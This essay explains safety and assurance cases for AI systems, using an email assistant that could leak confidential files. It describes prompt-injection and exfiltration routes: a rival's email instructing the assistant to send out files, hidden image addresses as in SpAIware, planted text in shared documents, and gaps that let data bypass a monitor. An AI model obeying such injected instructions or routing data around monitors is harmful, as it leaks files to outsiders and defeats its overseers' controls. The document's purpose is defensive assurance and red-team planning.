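A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops before it reaches an obstacle". The *evidence* might be test results, a code review or maintenance records. The *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, and the *assumptions* are statements that the argument depends on but does not prove.

People sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case that goes straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. If the evidence is that testers could not get the model to carry out such an attack, the case still has to explain why they would have succeeded with a model that was capable of it.

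Safety arguments rarely prove anything with certainty, so a good case also covers how each claim could fail. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A *rebuttal* is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log showing that a confidential draft left the company. An *undercutting* challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the testers examined last month's version of the assistant, the claim may still be true, but their results no longer support it well.

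### A case for the office assistant

Ruth's employer wants to claim that the assistant will not send confidential files outside the company. "Send" has to cover every way data can leave through the assistant, including text copied into an email or a web address. The company's own lawyers may receive some files, so "outside the company" means "to anyone with no right to the file."

A file can get out only if the data bypasses the monitor, the monitor makes the wrong decision, the file has the wrong label, or the list of approved recipients includes someone it shouldn't. The case therefore needs four supporting claims.

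| Supporting claim | Kind of support | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the assistant sends passes through the monitor | Enforcement | Network settings, and scripts that try every tool and connection | The company knows every way out |
| The monitor blocks confidential data unless the recipient is on the approved list | Enforcement | Code review, and scripts that make hostile tool calls | Labels stay attached to copied text |
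| Confidential files have the right label | Statistics | A random sample that staff check by hand | The sample resembles the rest |
| Everyone on the approved list has a right to the files | Operating procedure | Approval records and a monthly audit | Staff remove people promptly |

The first assumption is the one whose failure could defeat the whole case. Suppose the assistant's answers can display images from outside servers, as ChatGPT's did in the SpAIware attack. The text of any file could then be sent out in an image's address. The claim would be false even with perfect labels, a perfect list and a monitor that correctly handled every request it received. By contrast, if staff are a week late in removing a former adviser from the list, only the files that adviser could receive are at risk.

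The third row is weaker than it looks. Suppose staff check 600 confidential files and find the right label on all of them. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.5% of such files could still lack a label, which is 200 files if the company has 40,000. That may be tolerable for accidents, since the assistant would have to pick one of the 200 and also pick the wrong recipient. But the rival can use his email to instruct the assistant to send him everything it finds, and the monitor would block all but those 200 files. Qi and colleagues explain more generally that accidental risks stay fairly stable once people have identified them, so past data predicts them reasonably well, whereas attackers keep changing their methods.

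The company can fix most of this by having the monitor treat every file without a label as confidential. The remaining danger is a file wrongly marked as public, which only the model's resistance to the rival's instruction would protect. An accurate top claim would therefore be that the assistant will not send out any file unless somebody has marked it as public or approved the recipient. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes direct claims of safety from claims that safety holds only under stated constraints, and the company has evidence only for the constrained kind.

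Hawkins recommends dividing an assurance case into three types of argument, with explicit links between them. The *risk argument* explains how the system controls each danger. A *confidence argument* gives reasons to trust a piece of evidence, for instance that the people who checked the labels knew the company's rules. An *operational argument* covers what staff must do once the system is in use, such as keeping the list up to date. A case that mixes all three tends to become so long that readers cannot find the central argument.

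### York's methods for components and systems

Much established practice for assuring machine learning comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build a safety case for a learned component while developing it. The six stages cover the component's role, its safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full safety case for a component that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake. It reports that the AMLAS process yields 34 pieces of evidence.

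AMLAS turns requirements for the system into requirements for the model. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around each pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them.

The method assumes that the system's requirements are right and has developers record that assumption. A car travelling at 20 metres per second on ice, where it can slow by only 2 metres per second every second, needs 100 metres to stop, so even a detector that met the 50-metre requirement perfectly would not save the pedestrian.

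AMLAS calls for developers to plan how the rest of the system will cope with the model's errors. They log the errors they expect and design a response to each. In one of its examples, a detector cannot reach the required 80% accuracy in every frame, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. This helps much less if the errors cluster, so the assurance case also needs evidence about how often they cluster.

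A companion method, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole system. It starts from the conditions in which a system is meant to operate and the hazards that could arise there, then traces the safety requirements through the design. One of its eight stages deals with what happens outside the intended conditions. If Ruth's employer built its case around company mail and someone connected a personal mailbox, the assistant would have to detect this and switch to something safer, such as drafting replies without sending them.

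SACE assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". Its top claim covers the system's entire operational life, but its activities all take place before deployment, so the operator needs another method after that. AMLAS focuses mainly on models trained once on labelled examples, so it would suit a classifier that labels files as confidential much better than the language model that writes Ruth's emails.

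Both methods need additions to cover attacks. AMLAS mentions hostile inputs as one source of error, but its integration tests use scenarios that represent normal operation, and an attacker's inputs can fall outside those scenarios.

### The National Academies' research gaps

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that integrating machine learning safely into physical systems requires a new engineering discipline, and listed ten research gaps. Seven concern data, training, explanations and estimates of uncertainty. The other three concern verification, tests of whole systems, and measures of safety for particular tasks and conditions.

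The Academies distinguish evaluating a model from evaluating the system that contains it, in the setting where people will use it. Researchers have mostly studied whether models perform well under expected conditions, and have begun to study slightly unusual ones. They have largely neglected recovery from conditions that nobody predicted. The most important gap for an assurance case is in evaluating whole systems, where the Academies found little guidance of any kind for integration, deployment or operation.

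They also judged that existing verification methods cannot feasibly scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as Copilot. This supports basing the strongest parts of the assistant's assurance case on the monitor, which is small enough for people to inspect.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable models have adopted the term too. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen arguments that a safety case might use. They considered how soon developers could make each argument, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. No argument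 got full marks on all three, but monitoring was among the highest rated.

Some assurance cases rest on the claim that a model is not capable of serious harm. Whether this claim holds depends on the system around the model, because a new tool can supply an ability the model lacks. Jones and colleagues showed that a second model can do the same.

Feakins and colleagues object that most assurance cases for frontier models start too late. They argue that an airliner is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They think a frontier model's case should likewise begin before training. To limit knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, a developer could first consider what is in the training data. Since nobody can remove all the dangerous material from so much text, the developer would then add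 refusal training, followed by further safeguards, and a named person would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

Engineers can calculate how a thicker wing spar changes the load it can carry, but nobody has an equivalent method for predicting how removing a set of documents will change a model's answers. Until someone does, an assurance case for a machine-learning system will have to rely more on tests of the finished system than one for an aircraft does.

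Deciding which risks to accept is also difficult when the possible harm is extreme. British practice requires companies to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can stop when more protection would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues note that a tiny chance of human extinction seems to have infinite severity, and suggest that this rule eases the difficulty. But if the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing the risk is disproportionate, so companies can't use the rule to decide when to stop until somebody puts a finite value on the harm.

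### Arguments that justify a decision already taken

The best-known failure of a safety case concerns a Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the accident, found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses this example to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss, so supporters of safety cases also cite him.

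Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, is the most prominent critic of assurance cases. According to Hawkins, one of the problems she identifies is confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. The problem gets worse if they write the case after development, when changes are expensive. *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, includes the objection that reviewers have the same bias.

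In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who reviewed the paper, called this a bold statement. Comparing industries cannot show whether safety cases work, because offshore drilling is dangerous with or without one.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly argues that frontier safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This describes a good case fairly, but it does not show that a company facing a launch deadline will produce one.

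Habli, Alexander and Hawkins deny that people only write safety cases at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible problem. To counter this bias, Hawkins proposes making developers challenge each level of the argument before moving to the next. In his example, the developers of an insulin pump list low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection as hazards. One challenge is that patients might modify the pump, which the developers rebut with tests showing that it is tamper-proof. Another is that the list may be incomplete, and experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials. The developers add the allergy to the list and must then show how they control it.

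The pump is an invented example, so it cannot show that the method reduces bias, and the developers are still challenging their own work. Bringing in outsiders should help. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) used two workshops in which defence officials and outside experts looked for "defeaters", reasons why an argument might fail. A company can also set the pass mark before it runs a test. It can record each time the case changes the design, since a case that has never changed anything was probably written to justify a decision. For the assistant, the sample of labels led to a safer default for unlabelled files.

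### What a red team should attack

A *red team* is a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission. Its limits should come from the threat model rather than from what is convenient to test. The rival can send email, buy the same product and practise on his own copy, so the red team should be allowed to do the same. It should also know how the defences work and be free to attack the assumptions in the case by planting text in shared documents and saved notes, looking for ways round the monitor, and trying to deceive the employee who approves new recipients. The company can protect its real files by using a fake contract and test accounts.

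The team needs to test the controls and the model separately as well as together. It can replace the model with a script to check whether the monitor works regardless of what the model produces. It can also run the real model with the monitor switched off to measure how often an injected instruction succeeds. If the team attacks only the finished product and fails, nobody will know which safeguard stopped the attack, or what would happen if a later update weakened that safeguard.

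Suppose injected instructions succeed against the bare model 2% of the time, and the monitor blocks every resulting email, so the product leaks nothing in that test. This doesn't show that the model is robust, because the same model would still leak 2% of the time in another product without a monitor. The 2% also doesn't reliably predict how the product will perform, because the product may have a way to leak data that the monitor misses, or the documents it adds to the prompt may make the attack more likely to work. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attacks in one environment but often failed in another, which shows how large such differences can be.

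Red-teaming provides little evidence about ordinary accidents, such as confusing two people called Tom. AMLAS suggests checking for these with a *shadow deployment*, in which the new system runs alongside the existing one without affecting anything. The assistant could prepare emails for a month while Ruth went on sending her own, and her employer could count how often the two chose different recipients.

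An independent reviewer should see the results of all these tests, including the failures. The reviewer also needs to know how hard the red team tried, because two people finding nothing in two days is much weaker evidence than ten people finding nothing in a month.

### What each change invalidates

The National Academies warn that small changes to data, model parameters, configuration or surroundings can greatly affect a system's behaviour. An assurance case records which evidence supports which claim, so the company can work out what to check again after a change. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) identifies two earlier studies that used security cases in this way, to control the effects of incremental development.

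| Change | Recheck | Should still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Injection tests, shadow deployment | Monitor tests that used scripts |
| New system prompt | Injection tests, shadow deployment | Monitor tests that used scripts |
| New tool | Ways out, the monitor's rules, injection tests | Sample of labels |
| Permission to search more files | Sample of labels, harm from a leak | Tests that all traffic passes through the monitor |
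| New version of the monitor | Both enforced claims | Sample of labels, approval records |

The last column is not completely safe. A more capable model might find a way out that the scripts never tried, so a large improvement in the model is also a reason to look for new routes. Evtimov and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on deployed products, described models as slow to patch and preferred to surround them with defences that engineers could replace quickly. Replacing a defence also calls for a recheck, as with the monitor in the last row.

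Some changes happen without the company's knowledge. Microsoft chooses which model runs each Copilot feature, so Ruth's employer could end up using an assistant that nobody there has tested. The employer can ask for a contract term requiring notice of model changes, record the version in every log entry, and run a small set of fixed tests each night. The fixed tests will catch a large change in behaviour, which can show when to repeat the full tests, but they cannot replace the full tests because they will not catch a new weakness.

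### Incident reports and official guidance

Incident reports can supply evidence that tests did not. One report of a file leaving by an unknown route is enough to disprove the claim that everything passes through the monitor, and the company should suspend the affected feature until it has closed that route. A mislabelled file only changes the estimate of how often files are mislabelled. Blocked attempts are also evidence. If the monitor blocked three emails per week before a model update and forty per week after it, the new model is probably making more mistakes or obeying more injected instructions, even though nothing has leaked.

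A report is much more useful if it records the model, prompt, tools and permissions in use at the time, because otherwise nobody can tell which version of the assurance case it contradicts. A lack of reports proves little, since Ruth would notice a missing attachment but would probably never learn that an invisible image had leaked a draft.

The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, covers AI systems in general, not just agents. It says developers should treat a major update to a system as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. Developers should also help operators evaluate changes, for example by giving them early access to a new version. David C's article for the National Cyber Security Centre also recommends limiting agents' privileges and logging their failed tool calls.

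Following this advice gives Ruth's employer evidence for the operational part of its case. It does not show that confidential files stay inside the company, because a firm could log every failed tool call and files could still leave through an image route that nobody has found.
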